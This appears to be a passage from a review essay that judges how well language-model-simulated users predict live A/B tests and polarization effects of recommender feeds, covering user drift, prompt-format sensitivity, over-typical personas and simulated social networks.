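| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.0 |

The rank correlation across the six page counts is 0.83, but the simulation gets the direction of the effect wrong in all three tests.

### Settings chosen by simulation

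The researchers also used their simulators to choose settings for a live recommender. The first four rows of this table show their reported results. The last row comes from a different experiment with no real users.

| | Share of items viewed | Items liked | Page at exit | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.521 | 5.44 | 3.21 | 3.82 |
| Settings chosen by nDCG | 0.535 | 5.52 | 3.26 | 3.86 |
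| Settings chosen by SimUSER | 0.561 | 5.80 | 3.87 | 4.09 |
| Settings chosen by ContextSim | 0.589 | 6.12 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Simulated film viewers | 0.521 | 5.31 | 3.22 | 3.82 |

People visited 29% more pages with ContextSim's settings than with the original settings. The settings chosen by nDCG, an offline score, made little difference. If these numbers are right, they are the best evidence that synthetic users can improve a real recommender.

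*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* states that the results come from real logs collected after deployment, but it doesn't describe random assignment, the number of users, or margins of error. The first three rows are identical to those Bougie and Watanabe published in 2025, so only the ContextSim row is new. If the researchers measured it later than the others, a change of season or an update to the app could explain part of the increase.

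The last row is from the AlignUSER paper, in which Bougie and colleagues had simulated users browse films chosen by MultVAE, a standard recommender. Every number in the row is within 3% of the corresponding number for the food platform's original settings. There is no obvious reason why real people choosing food should behave so much like simulated people choosing films. The language model supplied the simulated users' satisfaction scores, but the papers don't explain how the live platform measured satisfaction.

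The match could be a coincidence and doesn't prove that the live results are wrong. But without more information about how the researchers obtained the live results, they are weak evidence that the simulators work.

Visiting more pages isn't necessarily good for users. People on a food platform may visit more pages because they enjoy browsing or because they can't find anything they want to eat.

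### News articles and playlists

In *LLMEvalRec*, Ma, Tripathi and colleagues at Amazon (2026) ranked news recommenders twice, once using real clicks from MIND, a public dataset, and once using clicks by synthetic users. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97, averaged over four standard scores. Both rankings were offline, so this figure does not measure how well synthetic users predict live results. Simulated users who clicked at random gave a correlation of −0.05, and a simple rule that picked articles similar to those a person had read gave 0.4.

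The 0.97 also covers only four recommenders, which Ma and colleagues chose from among the best and the worst on the real data. These are easier to rank than recommenders of similar quality. Ma and colleagues published scores for nine recommenders, and across all nine the rank correlation for nDCG over the first ten articles is only 0.40. NAML, for example, came third on the real clicks and last on the simulated ones.

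Ma and colleagues made one comparison with live results, for a news service still in development. Over one week in 2024, its users clicked on 2.92% of articles from a ranker with hand-written rules and 3.84% from one that learned from clicks. The simulation also favored the learning ranker. But a random guess between the two would be right half the time, and the service had fewer than 1,000 users, all internal. Ma and colleagues say that ordinary A/B tests lack statistical power in this situation, which makes the live result an unreliable standard for judging the simulation.

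Bonin and colleagues had language models read two playlists or two lists of news articles, each with ten items, and choose the one that better suited a particular user. Models tend to favor a list because of its position in the prompt, so they asked six times, swapped the order half the time, and took a majority vote.

They then used these votes to rank six recommenders and compared the result with rankings based on logged data. Kendall's τ for the language model was between 0 and 0.40, depending on how the logged score weighted accuracy and variety. For two methods that reweight logs, it was 0.80 and 1.00 when accuracy had the most weight, but −0.40 and −0.20 when variety did. The language model's ranking was therefore more stable, though this is of little use if the ranking is unrelated to the right one. With six recommenders, none of these values is statistically significant.

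Bonin and colleagues propose this method only as a filter before live tests. They acknowledge that someone still has to run a live test alongside the simulation to find out how well the two agree. They looked for public data to use instead of a live test but found none suitable.

### Sixty-seven marketing tests

Hut and Masoero did one of the most careful validations outside recommendation. They simulated the 67 marketing tests mentioned earlier, which all measured how often people clicked. In a typical task, the model gets a description of a customer and a banner, such as one offering free shipping, and predicts whether the customer will click.

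Each simulation used simulated versions of 1,000 customers who had taken part in the live test. Every simulated customer saw both versions in random order, which isn't possible in a normal live test. This removed the random differences between two separate groups and made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller. Achieving the same precision with separate groups would take almost six times as many simulated customers.

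The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 70% of tests, a sign accuracy of 0.70. A coin flip would score 0.50, and always guessing "positive" would score 0.57, since most of the recorded effects were positive. The simulation got about nine more tests right than always guessing "positive" would have.

The highest score one can expect is also well below 1, because the live tests were noisy and some probably recorded the wrong direction for the effect. Hut and Masoero estimate that two runs of the same test would agree 69% of the time, and they use that figure as a ceiling for any forecast that is no more informative than a second live test.

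A forecaster who somehow knew the true effects could do better than the ceiling. Suppose each live test has a probability r of recording the true direction. Two runs agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

This equals 0.69 when r is about 0.81, so someone who knew every true effect would match about 81% of the recorded directions, or fewer if some tests are noisier than others. A trivial rule matches 57% on this set of tests, so perfect knowledge would improve on it by at most about 24 percentage points.

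Hut and Masoero conclude that the score of 0.70 is not clear evidence that the simulation can tell good changes from bad ones. The score looks good within that range, but its standard error is 0.06, and the simulation tended to predict positive effects too often.

The simulated and live results led to the same decision in 41% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. A version was labeled "launch" if the probability of a positive effect was above 66%, "harmful" if it was below 33%, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The simulated effects were large enough to push the probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the simulated result looked conclusive even when the live result was inconclusive.

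### Why simulated effects are too large

The average error in the simulated effects was several times the size of a typical live effect. Simulated customers react much more decisively than real ones to a difference between two versions, which Hut and Masoero call "behavioral amplification." One likely reason is that most people barely notice a banner, while a language model has to read it and make a decision about it.

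They divide the error of a simulation into two parts:

simulated effect − true effect = approximation error + subsampling error

The approximation error is the error the researchers would get even if they simulated every customer in the test. The subsampling error is the additional error from simulating only some of them. Suppose a new banner raises the click rate by 0.2 percentage points. Simulating every customer would give an increase of 3.0 points, and simulating 1,000 of them happens to give 3.4. The approximation error is then 2.8 points, and the subsampling error is 0.4 points. Simulating more customers can remove the subsampling error but not the approximation error.

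Part of the approximation error comes from what the persona leaves out. Two customers with the same age, tastes and purchase history may respond differently because one is in a hurry or has already bought the advertised item elsewhere. Even a perfect model of behavior couldn't distinguish between them from the persona alone.

### Calibration and the forecast of zero

Calibration adjusts simulated responses to match known real behavior. Hut and Masoero first simulated a period before each test, when all customers still had the old version. They compared the simulated clicks with the same customers' real behavior, fitted a correction, and applied it to the simulated test.

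For an invented example, suppose that real customers clicked 3% of the time if their simulated counterparts clicked, and 1.5% of the time if they did not. A simulated click then counts as 0.03 of a click, and a simulated non-click as 0.015. If the new banner raises the share of simulated customers who click from 30% to 36%, the calibrated rates are

old version: 0.30 × 0.03 + 0.70 × 0.015 = 1.95%

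new version: 0.36 × 0.03 + 0.64 × 0.015 = 2.04%

The estimated effect shrinks from 6 percentage points to 0.09.

On 16 of the tests, calibration reduced the squared error about 77-fold, after subtracting the part caused by noise in the live results. This means the typical error fell to about a ninth of its previous size.

Any method that shrinks the estimates enough would also greatly reduce the error. Suppose a true effect is 0.1 points and the simulation predicts 1.0. The squared error is 0.9² = 0.81. Predicting no effect gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, which is 81 times smaller and requires no simulation. Hut and Masoero don't compare their calibrated estimates with a forecast of zero, so we can't tell whether the simulation added useful information about the size of the effects.

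This kind of calibration can't correct an effect simulated in the wrong direction either. In the example, more simulated clicks always mean a higher calibrated rate, so if the simulation wrongly shows the new banner getting more clicks, the calibrated estimate will too. The correction also relies on behavior under the old version, which may not reliably predict how strongly people respond to a change.

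### How much the question matters

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy on 40 tests of visual designs from an online shop. Half the tests measured clicks and half measured subscriptions. The researchers, also at Amazon, used 935 personas based on real customers' behavior and tried four ways of asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the designs.

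| Question | Sign accuracy, clicks | Sign accuracy, subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One design at a time, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| One design at a time, rating from 1 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Both designs together, yes or no | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Both designs together, rating from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

When the model saw one design at a time, it did no better than chance at predicting the test result. Showing it both designs together improved its accuracy, probably because the model tends to rate everything too favorably and that bias cancels out in a direct comparison. But real users in an A/B test see only one version, so the side-by-side comparison simulates their situation less closely.

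The best format, rating both designs together, got 31 of the 40 tests right (0.78) with Sonnet. Random guessing would very rarely do that well, even if the researchers picked the best of four attempts. But with only 20 tests of each kind, the margins of error are about 20 percentage points. The best format may also differ between models. Over all 40 tests, rating both designs together scored 0.70 with the smaller Claude Haiku and 0.60 with the larger Claude Opus.

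Benomar and colleagues also left out tests with unclear results. They started with more than 90 tests and kept those in which the effect was probably positive, probably negative or close to zero. This makes the scores easier to interpret, because the recorded directions are more likely to be correct. But a platform can't apply the same filter to a new ranking change, since it doesn't know in advance whether the live result will be clear. Accuracy on new changes is likely to be lower.

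The model's scores depended on the personas. Without one, it scored 0.45 on clicks and 0.65 on subscriptions. With only demographic information, such as age and income, it scored 0.65 on clicks and 0.30 on subscriptions. Personas based on a public dataset of online purchases did about as well as those based on the shop's own data, which should help researchers who don't work at a large platform.

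Personas of customers with long purchase histories predicted clicks with an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a more representative set. Most customers don't have such long histories, so a platform may have to choose between more accurate personas and more representative ones. Hut and Masoero warn that if a platform uses simulation to decide which changes to test, it may reject changes that would benefit groups the model represents poorly.

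### Results from other online shops

*SimGym* (2026) tests synthetic users that can see web pages. Across 50 online shops, they correctly predicted in 77% of cases whether people would add items to their carts more or less often. The correlation between the simulated and real changes was 0.55, so the simulation also gave some information about the size of the effects.

These results required a full persona that described the type of buyer and what they intended to buy. Without the type of buyer, accuracy fell to 44% and the correlation fell to nearly zero. When the persona gave only a target product, accuracy was 51%.

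An earlier system, SimAB, generates its personas from screenshots of the versions under test. Benomar and colleagues report that its predictions matched the results of 67% of 47 tests. The table compares the main results, with approximate 95% margins of error.

| Study | What it covers | Direction right | Simpler method on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | 67 marketing tests, clicks | 70% ± 12 | 57% (always "positive") |
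| Benomar and colleagues | 20 design tests, clicks | 75% ± 20 | 45% (no persona) |
| Benomar and colleagues | 20 design tests, subscriptions | 80% ± 18 | 65% (no persona) |
| SimAB | 47 A/B tests | 67% ± 13 | Not given |
| *SimGym* | 50 shops, additions to cart | 77% ± 12 | 51% (product only) |

The accuracies are fairly similar but not directly comparable, because the studies selected their tests differently and some live results were noisier than others. Together, the five results suggest that synthetic users with detailed personas can often predict which of two designs will do better. None of them involves a recommender that learns from its users or changes what they see over several weeks.

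All these studies also analyzed tests that had already ended. Hut and Masoero point out that they knew exactly which customers had encountered each version. Before a launch, the platform would have to predict which customers would encounter each version too.

### From clicks to harms

The live outcomes in these studies are page visits, clicks, likes, subscriptions, additions to a cart and the food platform's unexplained satisfaction scores. Most are things people do within a single visit. None of the studies compares simulated and live results for polarization, compulsive use or manipulation.

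Even accurate predictions of page visits or comments wouldn't show whether people wanted to spend the extra time, or whether they became more hostile to the other party.

Small or rare effects are also hard to predict. Benomar and colleagues tested their method on public ratings of books, jokes and films, and found that it predicted large differences much better than small ones. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, even 1,000 perfectly realistic synthetic users would produce only about one case under each version of the recommender.

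To validate a simulator for one of these harms, a platform would need past A/B tests that measured that harm. It would need about 110 of them to distinguish a simulator that is right 70% of the time from a rule that is right 57% of the time, using the same statistical conventions as for A/B tests. None of these studies had that many, even for clicks.

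## Errors that the language model brings into a simulated experiment

If no past test has measured a harm, a platform can judge a simulation of that harm only indirectly, based on where language models tend to go wrong. Errors that are the same under both versions of a recommender cancel out when the versions are compared, but errors that depend on the version can't be distinguished from a treatment effect.

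### When the feed changes who the user is

A real person's traits exist before a test begins, but a language model infers any traits missing from a synthetic user's persona from everything in its prompt, including the feed. Changing the feed can therefore change the user. Lin, Yun and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) call this error user drift in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, two AI health coaches talk to the same simulated 30-year-old man. When the coach uses technical language, the model simulates a serious athlete. When the coach speaks in general terms, it simulates a less active man. If the simulated user is happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the less active man may be easier to please.

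Let L stand for the traits in the persona, X for all of a person's traits, and A for the version shown. In a randomized test with real people who fit the persona,

average outcome under version a = sum over X of P(X | L) × average outcome for people with traits X under version a

In a simulation, the first factor changes:

average outcome under version a = sum over X of P(X | A = a, L) × average outcome for people with traits X under version a

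The mix of people who fit the persona, P(X | L), is the same in both arms. But the model infers the mix from the persona and the feed together, which gives P(X | A, L), so the two arms can contain different people.

A simulated test of an angrier feed is meant to predict how the feed would change people who don't have one yet. Shown that feed, a language model may instead infer that the simulated user is already partisan. The inference is reasonable because language models learn from text about people on real platforms, where those with angry feeds are probably more partisan than average, partly because the recommender gave them what they responded to.

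Suppose the persona is a 42-year-old nurse from Ohio, with no mention of politics. Half the real people who fit this description are moderates and half are strong partisans. The experiment measures how warmly they rate the other party, from 0 to 100, and the angrier feed lowers everyone's rating by 2 points. All the numbers are invented.

| | Old feed | Angrier feed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by a moderate | 45 | 43 |
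| Rating by a strong partisan | 15 | 13 |
| Average among real people (half moderates) | 30 | 28 |
| Share the model plays as moderates | 60% | 30% |
| Average in the simulation | 33 | 22 |

The simulation shows a drop of 11 points, but the feed causes only 2 of them. The other 9 come from replacing moderates with partisans, and would appear even if the model predicted each kind of person's responses perfectly. Drift can also hide harm when the model infers from an angry feed that the user enjoys arguments, because the simulated user may then seem less upset than real newcomers would be.

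In an early study of simulated shopping, *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) randomly varied the prices of 40 grocery products and asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in other details. When today's price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, which a randomly chosen price today can't affect. About 1,000 Americans who took a matching survey were less willing to buy as prices rose, but the model's simulated purchases first increased with price and then fell.

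### Checking for drift and reducing it

Lin and colleagues test for drift with negative controls, which are traits that the treatment can't affect. If simulated users report a different racial mix after one feed than after the other, the arms contain different people. The size of the difference is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over possible answers of |share giving that answer in one arm − share giving it in the other|

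For example, suppose that after seeing the old feed, 40% of simulated users say they voted Republican in the last election, 40% say they voted Democratic, and 20% say they didn't vote. After the angrier feed, the shares are 50%, 46% and 4%. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.16) = 0.16.

Some distance arises by chance. Even without drift, an evenly split yes-or-no trait gives an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 runs of a persona in each arm, and about 0.25 with five. A platform can measure this baseline by comparing two sets of runs on the same feed.

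The choice of trait also matters. Lin and colleagues used race, citizenship, party, ideology and opinions on other political issues. The last three would be poor controls in a long test for polarization because the feed might really change them, so a past vote is safer.

To reduce drift, the researchers ask the simulated users in both arms about another trait, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the persona in both arms, and run the experiment again. In the example above, they could ask how partisan the nurse was before the test. The answer they picked would make her a moderate 45% of the time in both arms, the average of 60% and 30%. If the model kept to the assigned answer, the simulated averages would be 28.5 and 26.5, and the effect would be the correct 2 points.

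Lin and colleagues tried this on six models in three settings. The first was a survey in which simulated users read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two, the simulated users talked with an AI recommender instructed to be positive or negative about a certain book or movie.

Before any repair, the arms differed substantially in most cases. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the small Gemma 3 4B drifted much more. With movies, it and GPT-OSS-20B hardly drifted. Lin and colleagues suggest that more capable models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context, though the survey result for Gemma 3 4B doesn't fit that explanation.

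In the survey, the repair reduced the distance, but in several models the distance first rose when the researchers added region, income, education and marital status. It fell when they added religion, and fell further when they added questions close to the topic, such as how immigration affects the local economy. The repair clearly worked for Gemma 4 31B with both books and movies. It also worked for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 4B with books, and for two versions of Qwen3-30B with movies, but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The Gemini result is the least certain because it is based on ten personas with five runs each.

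The estimated treatment effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. That suggests drift had distorted them, but a stable estimate can still be wrong, and the researchers ran no matching experiment with people. Adding traits to the personas can also narrow or shift the whole simulated population. In a polarization test, the persona would have to describe the views the user held before the test. If it said only that she is a moderate, the model might keep her moderate whatever the feed contained.

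Adding detail to a persona can make predictions less accurate. Gui and Toubia started with 14 demographic traits and added psychological ones until they had 30. The error in predicted purchases fell at first and then rose. When they told the model the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check competing prices. Similarly, mentioning politics in a persona may make politics affect which recipe a synthetic user chooses.

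### Sensitivity to format and setup

Some design choices that seem trivial have very large effects. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of synthetic players played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona, a strategic player who wants to maximize long-term payoff, was written as prose, bullet points or a table. Switching from prose to bullет points lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by about 1 percentage point with DeepSeek V3.2.

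Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives similar figures:

| Model | Change in cooperation, prose to bullets | Change in cooperation, prose to table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 points | −14.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 points | −36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 points | −7.7 points |

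The formats aren't perfectly equivalent, since the bulleted persona makes being competitive a separate instruction. But few researchers would expect this difference to cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98% to 23%. Interaction made the problem worse, as the same change in format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points against opponents with fixed strategies.

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 users with fixed opinions on AI regulation, so polarization here means segregation of the network. Slightly more initial connections between like-minded users raised the share of replies and reposts within the same opinion group from 46% to 54%. The share was 76% when supporters of regulation had the most connections and 69% when opponents had the most.

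This sensitivity is not necessarily a flaw, because real networks differ in the same ways. A platform should copy its own network or limit its conclusions to networks like the simulated one. But the format of a persona doesn't correspond to anything about real users, and in the follow-up, the users GPT-5.2 simulated were noticeably less segregated when their personas were written in prose instead of bullets. The two papers also report different effects for a setting that matters for recommenders, the number of posts users see. Showing ten posts instead of five increased segregation with GPT-5.2 in the first paper but made no detectable difference in the second.

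Ye and colleagues therefore propose robustness audits, which repeat a simulation with reasonable alternatives at several levels.

| Level | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Agent (micro) | Language model, persona traits, memory |
| Interaction (meso) | Who sees whom, possible actions, timing of an intervention |
| System (macro) | Network, recommender, size and mix of the population |
| Representation | Format, wording and order of the same information |

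Researchers state their claim and what must stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect. They then run variations of the experiment and classify the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive. Exploratory studies need only modest checks, while claims about what an intervention will do need the most extensive ones.

To test a ranking change, the platform would have to run both versions of the ranking under each variation in format. The published experiments mostly show that the format changes the level of an outcome, such as cooperation. A change in level does not necessarily change the treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between the two versions.

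### Users who are too typical

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each with a persona based on one real participant in a European survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions. The persona accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The simulated answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with almost ten for the real answers. Asking the model again added only 12% as much individual variation as the persona leaves unexplained in real people.

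Such uniformity is a serious problem when a harm affects unusual people. Suppose hostility scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and scores above 80 are a concern. Among 10,000 people, about 230 would score above 80. If synthetic users had the same mean but half the standard deviation, fewer than one in 10,000 would.

Language models exaggerate the differences between groups, even though they make simulated people with the same profile too similar. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in simulated answers. When the task was to choose which group to target, the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large. More capable models were no better. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* tried 600 prompt designs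 across six models and found partisan gaps 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as in a 2024 US election survey. A simulation of polarization may therefore start with a population that is too divided.

Both errors make sense if the model gives the typical answer for a profile, as Suchecki and Florès argue. These errors may harm minorities most. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They conclude that the models misrepresent groups and understate the differences within them, which they trace to how developers train the models. If a ranking change harms only some members of a minority, a simulation that treats all members alike could easily miss the harm.

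### Politeness and other shared errors

Synthetic users are also too agreeable. In the customer conversations that *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) finds more hedging and face-saving in simulated messages, while real users write more about deliveries and problems with purchases. The same tendency in a simulated social feed would make it hard to foresee the angry comments that followed Facebook's 2018 reweighting, though the messages in these papers did not come from social feeds.

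Describing a persona as irritable may not be enough to make it act that way. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) cites a test of 25 models in which self-reported dispositions failed to predict behavior. Developers also train some models to stay neutral on sensitive subjects. Lin and colleagues suspect this is why the leading statements about immigration had no effect on Gemini 3 Flash. A platform could mistake that neutrality for evidence that a political feed is harmless.

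Users played by the same model tend to share its errors, so adding more of them helps less than it seems. If the correlation between their errors were 0.05 (an invented value), 10,000 synthetic users would provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. This calculation treats the whole simulation as one cluster and applies the same correction as for clustered users in an A/B test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* cites an analysis showing that correlated errors can bias an estimate by about 30% even when a model is right 90% of the time. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues found the same exaggerated group differences in all four of their models, which came from two families.

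### Remembering results instead of predicting them

A language model may have been trained on accounts of the experiment it is simulating. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, warn that an apparently spontaneous pattern may come from earlier studies in the training data. Facebook's 2018 reweighting would make a poor test case because a model that predicts angrier posts could be repeating the press coverage.

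Public datasets carry a similar risk. Researchers often test synthetic users on MovieLens, whose ratings have been available for years, so a model may predict a rating correctly partly because it saw that rating in training. It can't have seen how users respond to a new ranking change, so its accuracy could be lower there. Few researchers have checked this. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of 53 studies found only one that compared models with people on new scenarios.

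### The case for the method and attempts to improve it

The study by Hewitt and colleagues is among the more encouraging. Gui and Toubia report that it covered 70 US experiments and that GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, but the predicted effects were too large. Suchecki and Florès cite a comparison across 57 surveys on personal-care products, in which a model's ranking of product ideas by appeal reached about 90% of the reliability of repeating the survey with people.

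In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can overcome the known problems, and that simulations are already useful for pilot studies. They eventually want simulations to produce data that researchers could use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". A platform choosing which versions to A/B test doesn't need data nearly that good, since the live test will catch some of the simulation's mistakes.

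To increase variety, *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends asking the model for a range of answers with probabilities instead of a single answer. This may improve the spread of answers, but it doesn't give the model more information about individuals. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities, the models gave people's actual answers a lower probability than a simple statistical model based on demographics did.

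Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explained that the price is random and that each customer sees only one price. This reduced errors in every model they tried, by 1% to more than 60%. Some of the reduction may have another cause, because they also asked the model to predict a customer's answer as an expert instead of playing the customer.

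Training the model on human answers reduced its errors more than revising the prompt did. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted share of buyers was 53 percentage points with the original prompt and 40 with the revised one. Training on survey answers about other kinds of products cut these errors to 13 and 11 points. When Gui and Toubia added unrelated Amazon purchase records to the training data, the error rose to 23 points with the original prompt but only to 12 with the revised one. A platform's logs are mostly records of that kind, so if it trains synthetic users on them, it should label which data come from randomized tests.

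## Polarization: simulated feeds compared with field experiments

Researchers have studied how feeds affect political polarization both by simulating whole social networks and by changing the feeds of thousands of real people. The results are only loosely comparable because the simulations mostly measure who interacts with whom, while the field experiments mostly measure what people think and feel.

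### Measures of polarization

Political scientists call hostility to the other side affective polarization and usually calculate it from the 0-to-100 party ratings described earlier:

affective polarization = rating of own party − rating of the other party

Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 scores 50.

For the distance between opinions, a common measure is the variance. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, score opinions on a topic from −1 to 1 and calculate

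opinion polarization = average of (a user's opinion − the mean opinion)²

Four users with opinions of −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.25. If a feed moves all four to the right by 0.2, the variance is still 0.25. A feed can therefore change a population's politics without increasing polarization as measured by variance.

Simulations often measure the segregation of networks with the E–I index (external minus internal):

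E–I index = (ties across party lines − ties within a party) / (ties across party lines + ties within a party)

The E-I index runs from −1, when all ties are within a party, to 1, when all ties cross party lines. At −0.8, one tie in ten crosses party lines. The ties can be follows, likes or comments.

Some studies also report toxicity, a score that software gives a text for how rude or disrespectful it is. This score measures only the posts, though a toxic feed might also make people more hostile to the other party.

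### Three feeds on one simulated day

*Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) compared three feeds using 500 synthetic users played by GPT-3.5. The researchers based each persona on a Twitter user who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of political attitudes. The persona included the person's age, beliefs, news sources and hobbies, but left out politics if the person never discussed it on social media.

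The program first chose some users to post, favoring those who said they used social media often. Each received 15 news stories from July 1, 2020, and shared one with a comment. The program then chose users one at a time and showed each a feed, and the model generated that user's likes and comments. These responses affected the ranking for the next user. The simulation covered about one day, by the end of which 30% of users had liked and commented on posts.

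In the table, the percentages are E–I indices converted into the share of interactions that crossed party lines.

| Feed | Toxicity | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts with the most likes from the party opposed to the author's | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

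Opening the feed to everyone increased contact between the parties but also made the conversation more toxic. Ranking by likes from the opposing party (bridging) increased contact much more and made the conversation least toxic.

Some of these results follow from the setup. The researchers assigned each user 30 accounts to follow, mostly with similar politics, so the segregation under the first feed was an input. A bridging feed also selects posts that the other party likes, so a rise in cross-party likes is expected. The fall in toxicity is more informative because the ranking formula doesn't include toxicity.

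Törnberg and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary. They didn't ask people to judge the conversations, and they didn't measure whether any user's opinion of the other party changed.

### A platform where users build the network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, let the network form during the simulation. They again based 500 personas on the election survey, but this time GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a random user, who could write a post about a news headline, repost something, or follow someone. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

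Three patterns appeared in five runs of this basic platform:

- Users mostly followed people from their own party. The average E–I index was −0.84, so only about 8% of ties crossed party lines.
- Attention was very unequal. The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts.
- Strong partisans had slightly more influence. The correlation between partisanship and number of followers was 0.11, which means that partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in followers. In one run, the correlation was just 0.01.

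Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to how reposts build the network. When users repost something, their followers see its author and may start following that person. If users mainly repost what appeals to their own side, the network grows along party lines.

The researchers then tested six changes to the platform, with five runs of each. The follower counts are averages over the runs.

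| Change | Segregation by party | Followers of the most popular user | Advantage of strong partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | E–I index of −0.84 | 203 | Correlation of 0.11 |
| Strangers' posts in chronological order | No reduction | 56 | Larger |
| Lower ranking for widely reposted posts | No measurable change | 132 | No measurable change |
| Higher ranking for posts from the other party | Little change | 188 | Little change |
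| Higher ranking for posts that show empathy and reasoning | E–I index of −0.74 | 168 | Much smaller |
| Hidden follower and repost counts | Little change | 190 | Little change |
| Hidden biographies | Little change | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed spread attention much more evenly. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the feed also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unremarkable.

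Promoting empathy and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened this link. It also raised the share of ties across party lines from about 8% to 13%, though one of the five runs of the unchanged platform also reached 13%. Attention became slightly more concentrated because a few high-scoring posts received most of it.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the basic structure of social media, since they appeared without a recommendation algorithm. But the basic platform did have a simple one, which filled half of each feed with popular posts from strangers. The chronological version supports the conclusion better, because removing the popularity ranking didn't reduce segregation.

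They also describe the effects as upper bounds, since they made the changes stronger than a real platform would. That claim is doubtful because the four ranking changes left half of each feed unchanged, and real people might respond more strongly than synthetic users do.

### Simulating changes of opinion

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulated opinions directly. At each step, one user writes a post, and the language model updates the opinion of everyone who receives it. The model is given the recipient's current view, a description of the recipient's stubbornness, and the post. It outputs one of 11 verbal labels, which the program converts back into a number.

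Without recommendations, only a user's connections receive their posts. The researchers compared this with two kinds of recommendation, one that adds new connections to the network and one that shows individual posts to strangers. Both generally increased the variance of opinions and their average distance from neutral, by up to 0.12 in the main experiments, where each measure has a maximum of 1. But both kinds also deliver each post to more people, so some of the increase may come from the additional exposure rather than from the choice of recipients.

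The case for using a language model here is that it can respond to tone. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard mathematical model of opinion change, users combine their original opinion with the opinions around them:

new opinion = s × average opinion of connections + (1 − s) × original opinion

If s is 0.5, an original opinion of 0.6 and an average of −0.2 among the connections give a new opinion of 0.2, whether the connections are polite or insulting. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues report that synthetic users, by contrast, respond differently to neutral and aggressive posts that express the same view.

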